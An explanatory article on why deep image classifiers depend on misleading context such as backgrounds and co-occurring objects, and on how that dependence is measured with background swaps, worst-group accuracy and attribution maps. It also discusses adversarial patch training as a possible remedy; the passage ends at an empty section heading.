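# Reducing Image Classifiers' Reliance on Misleading Context by Training with Adversarial Patches

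## How image classifiers come to depend on context

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "ship" or "toaster". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters using a large collection of labelled photographs. The photographs mostly show objects in their usual places, such as cows on grass and ships on water, so the network often bases its answer partly on the grass or the water. This helps with typical pictures but causes errors on unusual ones, such as a cow on a beach.

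One of several proposed ways to reduce a classifier's reliance on context is to add adversarial patches to its training images. An adversarial patch is a small, visible region whose pixels are optimised, with no limit on contrast, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Training the network to give the right label despite the patch is supposed to make it rely more on the object itself. Whether this can work depends on where the reliance on context comes from, and much of it comes from the loss that ordinary training minimises.

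### What training minimises

Engineers who train a classifier first choose a loss function, a formula that turns each answer into a penalty. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A confident wrong answer costs a great deal and a confident right one almost nothing. The average penalty over all the images that might come up is the risk:

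$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and D for the distribution from which images and labels come. Training can't use all of D, so it lowers the average loss over the available images. An optimiser takes a small batch of them, computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

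The loss formula has no term for where in the image the evidence lies. A cow's outline and the green background behind it are both patterns of pixels, and using any pattern that helps predict the label lowers the average loss.

*Context* means everything in an image outside the object being classified, including the background, scene and other objects. *Context dependence* is how much a classifier's answer changes when the context changes but the object does not. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. Despite the word "spurious", the link is often real, as it is between cows and grass. Context is *misleading* when it points to a class other than the object's true class. A *context shift* occurs when the pairing of objects and contexts differs between training and use.

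Wildlife monitoring is a natural example of context shift. *WildIng* (2026), a model for recognising animals across regions, uses pictures from fixed cameras in the African savanna and in the semi-arid desert and woodland of the southwestern United States. The ground and vegetation differ between the two regions, but so do the animals (one collection has 46 classes, the other 16). If a classifier trained in one region were less accurate in the other, that alone would not show that the change in background was the cause.

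### A worked example with two cues

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a classifier must choose between two equally common classes and can use an object cue, which points to the right class 90% of the time, and a context cue, which does so 95% of the time. Given the true class, the two cues err independently.

The best way to combine the two cues is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more often each cue is right than wrong. The object cue has log-odds of ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20, and the context cue has ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. When both point to the same class, the sum is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. When they disagree, subtracting the smaller number from the larger leaves 0.75 in favour of the context cue's class, a probability of 68%. The classifier therefore always gives the answer the context cue points to, and the object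 cue only changes how confident it is.

Out of 1,000 training images, both cues are right for 855, only the context cue for 95, only the object cue for 45, and neither for 5. A classifier that followed the object cue whenever the two disagreed would classify the 45 correctly but misclassify the 95.

| Conditions | Rule that is optimal for the training data | Rule that uses the object cue alone |
|---|---|---|
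| As in training (context right 95% of the time) | 95% | 90% |
| Context uninformative (right 50% of the time) | 50% | 90% |
| Context always misleading | 0% | 90% |

Successful training can produce a classifier that depends on context. The classifier in the middle column is the most accurate one possible with these two cues on these data. Training for longer, or on a million more images from the same source, would produce the same classifier. Testing it on images from that source would give 95% accuracy and would not reveal the results in the other two rows.

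The rule changes only if the evidence changes. If the context cue were right less than 90% of the time in training, the object cue would outweigh it in every conflict. Stronger evidence from the object can also change the rule. Two independent object cues that are each right 90% of the time are worth 4.39 together, so they outweigh the context whenever they agree. Real cues come in degrees and overlap heavily, so these figures are not estimates for actual networks. But the example does show that it matters how reliable the context is in the training set and how much evidence the network gets from the object.

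### Shortcuts

In the example, context was the better cue, but networks also pick up incidental features when the intended ones would have worked equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls both situations shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

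Shortcuts can be defined by narrowing down the set of all possible rules a classifier could learn. Most rules do not fit the training images. Some fit those images but fail on new ones from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Of the rules that also work on new images from that source, some fail when the test images differ systematically from the training images, for instance because the objects have moved or changed size. These rules are shortcuts, and what remains is the intended solution. Testing only on images from the same source as the training images therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution.

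In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network, three layers with every unit connected to every unit in the next, to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, so it had learned position. Nothing in the data favoured position over shape, and the network's architecture partly explains why it learned position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

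"Reducing Image Classifiers' Reliance on Misleading Context by Training with Adversarial Patches" uses cows as its example from natural photographs. It cites 2018 work by Beery, Van Horn and Perona in which classifiers that recognised cows on grassland failed on cows at the beach. It also mentions the reverse error, in which a network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

### How collecting images strengthens the context cue

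Photographs on the web show objects in some settings far more often than in others. Kattakinda and Feizi (2022), in *FOCUS*, point out that a search for "ship" returns ships on water, so a dataset built from such searches also pairs ships with water. They tried to correct for this in their own dataset by searching for ten kinds of object in unusual settings, adding phrases such as "in rain" to the object's name, and having people check the results. The dataset still had only two pictures of deer in rain, compared with 742 of deer in sunshine.

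The choice of labels can create the same skew even when it doesn't exist in the real world. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train most classifiers in this literature, has two classes for aeroplanes, one for warplanes and one for airliners, and neither kind lands on water. Seaplanes are common enough in reality, yet Kattakinda and Feizi describe a plane on water as rare, if not absent, in ImageNet.

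Other objects in the frame can serve as context just as well as scenery. Skateboards usually appear with people, and *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical classifier comes to rely on the person and then misses a skateboard lying on its own. The paper reports that in COCO-Stuff, another standard collection, 2,209 images show skis with a person and 29 show skis without one. A network that got all 29 wrong would misclassify only 1.3% of the ski images because of them, so training does very little to make it learn what a ski looks like. Labels also usually state which objects are in the picture but not where they are, so nothing in the training signal ties the word "ski" to the pixels of the ski.

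More data of the same kind does not help much. Geirhos and colleagues argue that systematic biases persist in very large datasets. This is because, as in the two-cue example, a larger sample with the same 95% proportion has the same optimal rule.

### Easy features first

When several features predict the label, networks tend to learn the simple ones first and may never learn the others. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the loss and the optimiser as well as the data and architecture. With cross-entropy, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, because the loss is then close to zero and little drives further learning. Gradient-based optimisers tend to find simple functions, and large learning rates strengthen the bias towards simple patterns shared by many examples.

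A broad stretch of uniform green is plausibly easier for a network to learn than the shape of a cow in any posture from any angle. This is not certain, because the usual evidence that a feature is easy to learn is that networks learned it, and an explanation based on that alone would be circular. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this problem by listing what makes a solution easy to learn as an open question.

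*Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017) shows that networks can depend on features that people barely use. Jo and Bengio made altered copies of two collections of small images, one of house numbers and one of everyday objects. One filter removed fine detail, and another deleted a random tenth of each image's spatial frequencies. People could still recognise the digits and objects. They then trained networks on one version of the images and tested them on all the versions. Accuracy differed by as much as 28 percentage points between versions of the same test images. For networks trained on unaltered images, the largest drop on the copies without fine detail was at least 18 points.

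These statistics describe the whole picture, including the object, so the result concerns surface features in general and does not measure context dependence. Training on all three versions together closed the gap. Jo and Bengio doubted that a network trained this way had learned anything more abstract. They likened the method to adversarial training, as a useful regulariser that leaves the underlying problem in place.

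### Wide receptive fields

Convolutional networks take in context by design, as Singh and colleagues note. Each unit in the first layer computes its value from a small window of the image, often three pixels by three. A unit in the second layer combines a three-by-three window of first-layer units, so it depends on a five-by-five window of pixels. For a unit in the third layer, the window is seven by seven. The region of the image that can affect a unit is its *receptive field*. Most networks also shrink their internal maps between layers, which makes the receptive field grow much faster. A typical network then averages its last maps over all positions and computes the score for each class from these averages, which combine evidence from the object with evidence from the rest of the image.

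A network's representation of an object can also include these associations. Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, examined VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They showed it objects on plain white backgrounds, drawn from 73 pairs that occur together in life, such as an easel and a palette, and compared the activity patterns the objects produced in each layer. In the last hidden layer, the average ratio of similarity between paired objects to similarity between unrelated objects was 2.01, after the researchers removed two extreme pairs. For two examples of the same kind of object, the ratio was 3.05. The paired objects were no more alike than unrelated ones in their pixels or on a standard measure of edges.

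VGG-16 was trained only to name objects, so it learned the associations as a by-product. A similar internal pattern does not necessarily change the network's answer, and the study did not test whether a palette makes the network more likely to report an easel. But the study suggests that the network retains some contextual knowledge even when the background is removed from a picture.

### Network depth

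In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) found that deeper networks depend less on context, even though each additional layer widens the receptive field and so might be expected to increase that dependence. They cut objects of 27 kinds out of ImageNet photographs, ten examples of each, and placed them on plain white, on scenes typical for the object, or on atypical scenes. They used three typical and three atypical scenes per kind, which gave 270 images on white and 810 with each sort of scene. They tested seven residual networks (ResNets), a family that uses the same building blocks at different depths, with 6, 10, 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five most probable. Each network classified 38 sets of 243 images, with 81 images per condition.

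All seven networks did better on typical than on atypical scenes. The drop in performance on atypical scenes was largest in the networks with 6 and 10 layers and shrank with depth. The researchers compared the shallowest network with the deepest using the Mann–Whitney test, which counts how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. The 6-layer network had the larger drop in 1,420 of 1,444 pairings, or about 98% (p < .001). This count measures how consistently the two networks differed across sets of images, but not the size of the drop. It is also based on a single trained network at each depth.

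In the same study, the 6-layer network was more accurate with a typical scene than with no scene at all, so it was using evidence from the surroundings that it did not get from the object. Adding noise to only the object reduced accuracy modestly on typical scenes and steeply on atypical ones. Adding noise to only the background raised accuracy on atypical scenes.

They also slid a grey square across each image and recorded how much the score of the correct class changed. Covering the background changed the score less in deeper networks, but so did covering the object, both on white backgrounds and in typical scenes. Deeper networks may therefore be partly less sensitive to losing any one region, rather than simply relying less on the background and more on the object.

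In a second experiment, Seijdel and colleagues tested whether removing the background from training images helps networks learn. They trained ResNets of 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers on about 9,000 pictures of birds, elephants, zebras and horses, once with the full scene and once with the animal cut out, using ten random initializations. The two shallowest networks converged sooner on the cut-out animals. For the 6-layer network the Mann–Whitney U statistic was 0, meaning every run on cut-outs converged before every run on full scenes. That network also stayed more accurate with cut-outs throughout training, whereas the advantage soon disappeared in the deeper ones. The researchers conclude that a deep enough network learns to separate object from background without being explicitly trained to do so.

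In the two-cue example, depth would then raise the value of the object cue until it could outweigh the context. This interpretation fits, but the networks differed in more than depth. Deeper ResNets have more parameters and classify better in general. The 6-layer network also lacked residual connections, and the researchers trained it themselves but downloaded the others pretrained.

There is also evidence that adding depth eventually stops helping. Jo and Bengio compared networks of 92 and 200 layers and found that the extra depth barely narrowed the performance gaps between their filtered test sets. They studied a different kind of cue on much smaller images, and both of their networks were already deep, so the two studies can both be right. Depth has not eliminated the problem in practice, either. All eight well-known classifiers that Kattakinda and Feizi tested, including networks far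 deeper than six layers, lost between 15 and 20 points of accuracy on objects in uncommon locations.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

If the optimal rule for the training data is itself the problem, fixing it requires changing the data or the objective, and adversarial training changes both. It grew out of security research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a classifier get them wrong. The most common kind of alteration, a *norm-bounded perturbation*, spreads over the whole image and stays below a fixed size, which makes it hard to see.

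Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, allowed the change to be conspicuous but confined it to one region of the image. They optimised a single patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes, and printed it as a sticker. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They believe, but did not test, that networks must learn to detect the most salient item in an image because training images often contain several items but carry only one label, and that the patch works because it is far more salient than any real object. The sticker lay beside the banana, so it was part of the context as defined above, which makes patches interesting as a tool against context dependence.

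*Adversarial training* means training on inputs altered to raise the current model's error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form by putting a maximum inside the risk:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The symbol δ denotes the alteration, and S is the set of alterations the attacker may use. The inner maximization finds the allowed alteration that increases the current network's loss the most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even in this worst case.

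In practice, training alternates between altering the images and updating the parameters. For each batch of images, projected gradient descent starts from a random alteration in S, then repeatedly changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the result back into S if it has left. The parameters are then updated as in ordinary training, using the altered images with their correct labels unchanged.

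The protection that adversarial training gives depends on S, the set of allowed alterations. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by up to a small fixed amount. *Adversarial patch training* lets the pixels of one region take any value and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A low value of the objective means that alterations in S seldom fool the network, provided that the inner search finds the worst of them. It doesn't guarantee anything about alterations outside S, and neither set includes replacing a meadow with a beach.

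A patch also differs from a meadow because grass predicts cows in ordinary photographs, while an optimised patch predicts nothing about the label. A network can therefore learn to discount patches and still give grass its full 2.94. It may well become robust to patches without becoming independent of natural context, or the reverse.

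## Measuring how much a classifier depends on context

Researchers measure how much a classifier depends on context by changing or removing an object's surroundings, leaving the object as it is, and recording how the classifier's answers change. Accuracy on patched images does not measure this dependence. Most of these tests need an *object mask*, which marks each pixel as object or context. Someone testing a new classifier would usually check first whether the backgrounds alone predict the label, then swap backgrounds, then look at the cases where the classifier does worst, and finally examine which pixels it used.

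### Accuracy on the background alone

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a dataset called ImageNet-9 to measure how much classifiers depend on context. They grouped 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They hid the object in each image by either blacking out the rectangle that annotators had drawn around it or filling that rectangle with copies of a strip of the surrounding scene. Networks trained only on the blacked-out images correctly classified 42% of ordinary test photographs, and networks trained only on the filled-in images correctly classified 49%, compared with 11% for random guessing.

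These figures show that the backgrounds contain information about the label, but a network trained on whole photographs might not have learned to use it. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, a 50-layer ResNet (ResNet-50), on IN-9L, which has the same nine classes and about four times as many images. They then showed it the object-free pictures, and it correctly classified 43.6% of those with copied scenery.

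Chance is too low a baseline for this test, because hiding an object seldom removes all information about it. The size of the filled rectangle roughly indicates the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black, which had never seen a natural background, still classified about 23% of the object-free pictures correctly. An outline reveals even more. When Xiao and colleagues blacked out the object along its outline, the IN-9L network's accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 34.0% for the black rectangle. Some of that difference probably comes from the extra scenery that a rectangle covers, but an object's silhouette is also strong evidence of its class.

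Software can also paint over the hole with invented scenery. Xiao and colleagues avoided such tools because a program trained on photographs might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used one but had a person choose the region to remove and reject bad results. This gave them 1,137 backgrounds from ImageNet. Six representative classifiers, choosing among 1,000 classes, named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, about nine times as many as chance would produce.

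Agricultural datasets suit a simpler version of this test, in which the classifier sees only a small patch cut from the background. If someone photographed all the leaves with one disease on the same table under the same lamp, the classifier could identify the disease from a bare piece of table. The patch contains no hole or outline, but a tester must still check that it contains no leaf.

### Real photographs of the cue without the object

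In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) criticize masks because a tight mask leaves the object's shape visible, while a loose one hides so much of the picture that it no longer resembles a photograph. They looked instead for real photographs that contain the misleading cue but not the object, such as one of a bird feeder with no hummingbird.

To find the cues, the researchers split a trained network's score for each class into components, each capturing one way in which the training images of that class vary. For the ten most promising components per class, they started with a plain grey image and altered it to make the component as large as possible. A person then looked at this image, the training photographs that activated the component most, and maps of the regions responsible. If all of these mainly showed something other than the object, the person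 marked the component as spurious. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 233 ImageNet classes. They include graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. Feeders are visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds.

The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of these features with 75 photographs each. For feeders, the score is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability of "hummingbird" to a randomly chosen ordinary test photograph of a hummingbird than to a randomly chosen photograph of a feeder. The overall score is the average over the 100 features. A classifier that always gave the hummingbird photograph the higher probability would score 1, and one that could not tell the two apart would score 0.5.

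| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score on Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5, trained on the same classes | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained first on a larger set of classes | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G, pretrained on several large collections | 89.8% | 0.919 |

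The network adversarially trained against norm-bounded perturbations has the lowest score, which bears on whether adversarial training in general makes networks rely on the object. The comparison is unfair to this network, however, because Neuhaus and colleagues used it to find the features and kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers, including this one, gave the wrong class. A second adversarially trained ResNet-50, not used in the selection, scored 0.651, so selection probably doesn't fully explain the low score. Both networks are also much less accurate than the rest, and a network that gives real hummingbirds a low probability will separate them poorly from feeders whatever it relies on.

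Because the selected photographs had already fooled some classifiers, the scores also do not estimate how often a classifier errs on bird feeders in general. The photographs are better suited to comparing classifiers, particularly ones that were not used to select them.

### The background gap

Replacing the background is a different kind of test because the object remains in the image, and the classifier could still use it to find the right class. Xiao and colleagues cut the objects out of their ImageNet-9 test photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version, the new background came from the same class as the object. In another, it came from a class chosen at random. In a third, it came from the next class on the list, so objects of a given class always appeared on backgrounds from the same wrong class.

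Comparing accuracy on these composites with accuracy on the original photographs would blame the background for too much. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old scene, and these can confuse a classifier even when the new background suits the object. The *background gap* therefore compares two sets of composites that have the same flaws:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same-class backgrounds}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random-class backgrounds}}$$

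The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L has a published accuracy of 89.9% when the backgrounds match and 75.6% when they don't, a gap of 14.3 percentage points. The test set has 4,050 pictures, so the network got about 580 fewer right in the second case. If we treat the two versions of the test set as independent samples, the gap's standard error is about 0.8 points, so chance in the choice of pictures cannot account for the gap.

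The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50s from *Noise or Signal* on the main versions of the test set. The second and third networks trained on the same number of images, about a quarter as many as the first.

| Test pictures | Trained on IN-9L | Trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 | Trained on random-class backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 89.9% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
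| Random-class backgrounds | 75.6% | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Next-class backgrounds | 71.2% | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Object on black | 84.1% | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| **Background gap** | **14.3** | **20.2** | **−0.2** |

Comparing random-class composites with the original photographs would give a loss of 20.7 points for the first network, but 6.4 of those points are lost even when the background is of the right class. The last column provides a check on the measure. The backgrounds in that network's training images had no connection with the labels, so using them could not improve its predictions, and its gap is zero to within sampling error. It was also 13 points less accurate on original photographs than the network trained on ordinary ImageNet-9, so a small gap alone does not make a good classifier.

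In the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 13 to 22 points for those trained on IN-9L and 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet. They could not explain why the second group had smaller gaps. Training with finer class distinctions reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and in a separate experiment, adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference. Adversarial training with norm-bounded perturbations did not help either. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, although they were also better at naming the class from the background alone. A network may extract more information from a background but still give it less weight when an object is present.

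Xiao and colleagues also sorted individual photographs by which parts the network needed to classify them. They report that the network trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 needed the background to classify about 35% of test images correctly. This figure includes every photograph that the network classified correctly when whole but incorrectly with a random-class background. It is better read as an upper estimate, because rough edges in the composites must have caused some of those failures. The same network lost 12 points even on composites with suitable backgrounds. The original background caused errors on only 3% of the images, which the network would have classified correctly from the object alone. This fits the view that context mostly helps on typical photographs.

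The gap can be small simply because a network recognises almost nothing in composites and so has little accuracy left to lose. It also measures only the effect of backgrounds, where the background is everything outside the mask. If a person holding a skateboard falls outside the mask, replacing the background removes both the person and the street, and the gap does not show which of them mattered.

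FOCUS, a dataset by Kattakinda and Feizi, uses photographs of objects in unusual settings, which avoids pasting objects onto new backgrounds. But the setting also changes how the object looks. A deer in rain is darker and blurrier than one in sunshine, so part of any loss in accuracy could come from the deer's appearance rather than its surroundings.

### Backgrounds chosen to do the most harm

Testing with random backgrounds measures their average effect. To find the worst case, Xiao and colleagues paired each object with many backgrounds and checked whether any of them made the network predict the background's class. At least one did for 87.5% of the objects. Some backgrounds misled the network far more often than others. The most harmful one, taken from an insect photograph, made the IN-9L network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

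The 87.5% is a worst-case rate. It counts an object as a failure if even one background fools the network, so it can be high even when the network is right in most pairings of object and background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 450 backgrounds and each fooled the network on a random 1% of objects. About 99% of the objects would then fail with at least one background, even though the network would be right in 99% of pairings. Because a worst-case rate depends heavily on the number of backgrounds tried, it can only be compared with a rate measured on the same set of backgrounds.

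These backgrounds are adversarial only because someone selected them; they contain ordinary leaves and flowers, and nobody optimised their pixels. An *off-object patch*, an adversarial patch that covers no part of the object, also attacks from the surroundings, but its success rate measures robustness to patches and may be a poor measure of how leaves and flowers affect the classifier.

### Worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

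Average accuracy can also be high even when the classifier nearly always fails on a rare combination of class and context. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst. The usual example is Waterbirds, a small synthetic dataset by Sagawa and colleagues. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, the dataset places waterbirds and landbirds from one collection of pictures on water and land backgrounds from another. This gives four groups, and a classifier that relies on the background does badly on the groups with few images, such as landbirds on water.

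The two-cue example from the previous section shows how far average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ. Suppose the classes are waterbirds and landbirds, and the context is right for 950 of 1,000 pictures. Those 950 show 475 waterbirds on water and 475 landbirds on land, and the other 50 show 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. The rule that always follows the context has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The rule that uses only the object has 90% for both.

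A tester must know in advance which contexts to separate. If the groups are water and land, the test does not measure reliance on the colour of the sky. Small groups also make the result noisy. With 25 pictures and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 8 points, and taking the lowest of several noisy accuracies makes the result too low on average. Waterbirds images are also composites, so they contain pasting artefacts, although these affect all four groups.

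### Noise on the object and on the surroundings

One can also degrade a region instead of replacing it, adding noise only to the object and then only to the surroundings to see which hurts the classifier more. Seijdel and colleagues did this in their study of network depth and found that noise on the background raised accuracy in atypical scenes. The method depends on separating the regions correctly and does not always give a clear result. Neuhaus and colleagues note that earlier studies of ImageNet found no significant difference in classification performance between adding noise to regions showing spurious features and adding it to regions showing the object itself.

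In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared degrading the context with replacing it, leaving the object untouched in both cases. They degraded it with fog, snow, motion blur, noise or coarse pixels, and replaced it using four versions of ImageNet-9. They report that the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 95.9% on the original photographs to an average of 85.9% when the context was replaced and 93.4% when it was degraded, drops of 10 and 2.5 percentage points.

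Wrong context explains only part of the 10-point loss. Pasting in a background from the right class caused a loss of 6.3 points, and using one from a random class instead added another 5.8. The average also includes objects on black, where there is no context to mislead the network. The loss from fogging the background is smaller, but a fogged meadow is still recognisable and in its original place. The result therefore shows mainly that the network tolerates a degraded version of the right context, not that it pays little attention to context.

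Adhikari and colleagues kept only test images in which the context filled more than 30% of the picture. On these, a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L was 90.7% accurate with same-class backgrounds and 76.2% accurate with random ones. The gap of 14.5 points is almost the same as the 14.3 in *Noise or Signal*. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, the gap is 5.8 points, near the bottom of the range that Xiao and colleagues found for such networks.

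### The share of an attribution map outside the object

The tests so far compare a classifier's answers. An *attribution map* estimates how much each region of an image contributed to the answer, so it seems to measure context dependence from a single unaltered photograph. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, adds up the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, weighting each by how strongly the class score responds to it. Score-CAM instead weights each feature map by the score the class receives when the photograph is masked with that map.

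Adhikari and colleagues turned such maps into a number. Let A be the attribution map and M the object mask, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The share of the attribution that falls on the context is

$$V_C = \frac{\sum A \odot (1-M)}{\sum A}$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel and the sums run over all pixels. With Score-CAM, the share was below 40% for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and above 60% for the one trained on IN-9L. This agrees with their background gaps, since the network with the larger share also has the larger gap. The share was also higher for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, by roughly 20% on ImageNet-9.

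But this number is hard to interpret. When Adhikari and colleagues replaced the whole context with black, it still received more than 30% of the attribution, and replacing it with noise or a single average colour gave similar results. A score just below 40% for a natural context is therefore weak evidence of how much that context matters. Some of the attribution to the context may come from blurring. For an image of the usual size, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has only seven by seven positions, so its map has to be stretched to cover the image and spills over the edge of the object.

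The share also changed little between versions of ImageNet-9 on which the network's accuracy differed by more than ten points. In one of their examples, the map highlights a sofa while the network's top answers describe a lakeside. So a map can highlight the object even when the answer comes from the surroundings. It can also highlight surroundings that are blank.

Comparisons between small and large objects also need to account for how much of the image each object fills. Adhikari and colleagues found that the context received a similar share of attribution for objects filling less than 20% of the image and objects filling 30 to 50%, and concluded that size makes little difference. But a map spread evenly over the image would give the context more than 80% for the small objects and 50 to 70% for the large ones. Similar shares therefore mean that attribution was more concentrated on the small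 objects, relative to their size. Attribution maps are useful for finding suspicious regions, but changing a region and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes is a better test of whether the classifier depends on it.

### Semantic distance in 35 models

Most of the networks above are several years old, so their results don't show whether larger models and more training data have solved the problem. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers (which cut the image into small squares and process them together) and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. They pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 backgrounds to make 953,862 composites.

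Bersch and colleagues wanted to know how accuracy changes as the object and the background become less related, so they needed a measure of distance between classes. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The researchers used the angle between these lists as the distance and combined the results from ten classifiers. For each background, they then ranked all the classes by their distance from the class that had originally appeared there.

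Every model's accuracy fell as the distance grew. The loss between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 farthest was 9 to 19 points, averaging 14.5. The researchers checked whether pasting the objects could explain this. Placement, size and outline hardly varied with distance, and differences at the edges of the pasted objects had almost no effect. However, some cut-out objects were harder to classify than others. After the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between backgrounds, the average loss was 9.9 points.

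The measure of distance comes from classifiers, so the result could be circular. But accuracy also declined with distance in 21 models from families not used to build the measure, and when the researchers built distances from other networks. When they instead measured distance by how closely photographs of two classes resemble each other, or by the number of steps between the classes in a dictionary-like hierarchy, accuracy first fell and then rose as distance increased. So a background does the most harm when it is far from the object in the terms classifiers use to tell classes apart, which may differ from the terms a person would use.

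The decline is also an average over 260 backgrounds, and for 76 of them accuracy tended to rise with distance. Backgrounds with a strong decline were mostly natural scenes, while the exceptions were more often rooms, roads and other human settings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that people expect fewer kinds of object in a forest than in a house, and that models may have learned the same, but they did not test this.

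In one vision transformer, they also looked at which class each small square of the image pointed to. In some of the errors, many squares pointed to the right object, and the right class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. So a wrong answer on a misleading background does not always mean that the network missed the object. However, most of the additional errors at large distances showed little sign of the object in any square.

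### Objects without their usual neighbours

Backgrounds are only part of the context. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, studied the other objects in the picture. They measured how strongly two kinds of object go together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\left[\,p(i,j)\,/\,p(i)\,p(j)\,\right]}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here p(i) is the share of images containing object i, and p(i,j) is the share containing both i and j. The value is 0 if the two objects appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always appear together. If each object is in 1% of images and both are in 0.5%, they appear together 50 times as often as chance predicts, which gives a value of 0.74. In COCO, a standard collection of photographs with several labelled objects in each, a toaster has a high value with a microwave and a low value with a car.

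Gairola and colleagues compared models' accuracy on COCO photographs where an object appears with typical neighbours and on those where it appears with atypical ones. Every model for which they report this comparison was less accurate with atypical neighbours. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for a large version of Co-DINO, a detector, to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a model trained on about two billion images with captions. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million, had a gap of 9.5, so five times as much data did not reduce the gap. The detectors and the other models were scored differently, so their gaps are not strictly comparable.

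Some pairs of objects never appear together in real photographs, and researchers cannot add or remove an object's neighbours in a photograph. Gairola and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make 5,523 scenes, controlling the number of neighbours in each. They tested a smaller version of Co-DINO and a fine-tuned version of DINOv3, a network that learned from unlabelled images. When the object was alone and only the background differed, Co-DINO scored 2.9 points lower on atypical scenes, and DINOv3 scored 0.7 points higher. With four atypical neighbours, the gap was 8.2 points for Co-DINO and 40.6 for DINOv3.

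Generated pictures can contain badly drawn objects, and strange combinations might be harder to draw. To check this, the researchers asked people to list what they saw in 100 scenes with a single object and 100 scenes whose objects never appear together in COCO's training images. People named the main object in 98.3% of the single-object scenes and 97.3% of the unusual combinations, while DINOv3 identified it in 98.0% and 67.0%. This test used an early version of the scenes, but poor drawing can't easily explain a drop of 1 point for people and 31 for the network. Results also varied greatly with how the networks were trained. DINOv3 dropped by only 4 points when its training images had extra objects pasted into them.

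### A detector that ignored the background

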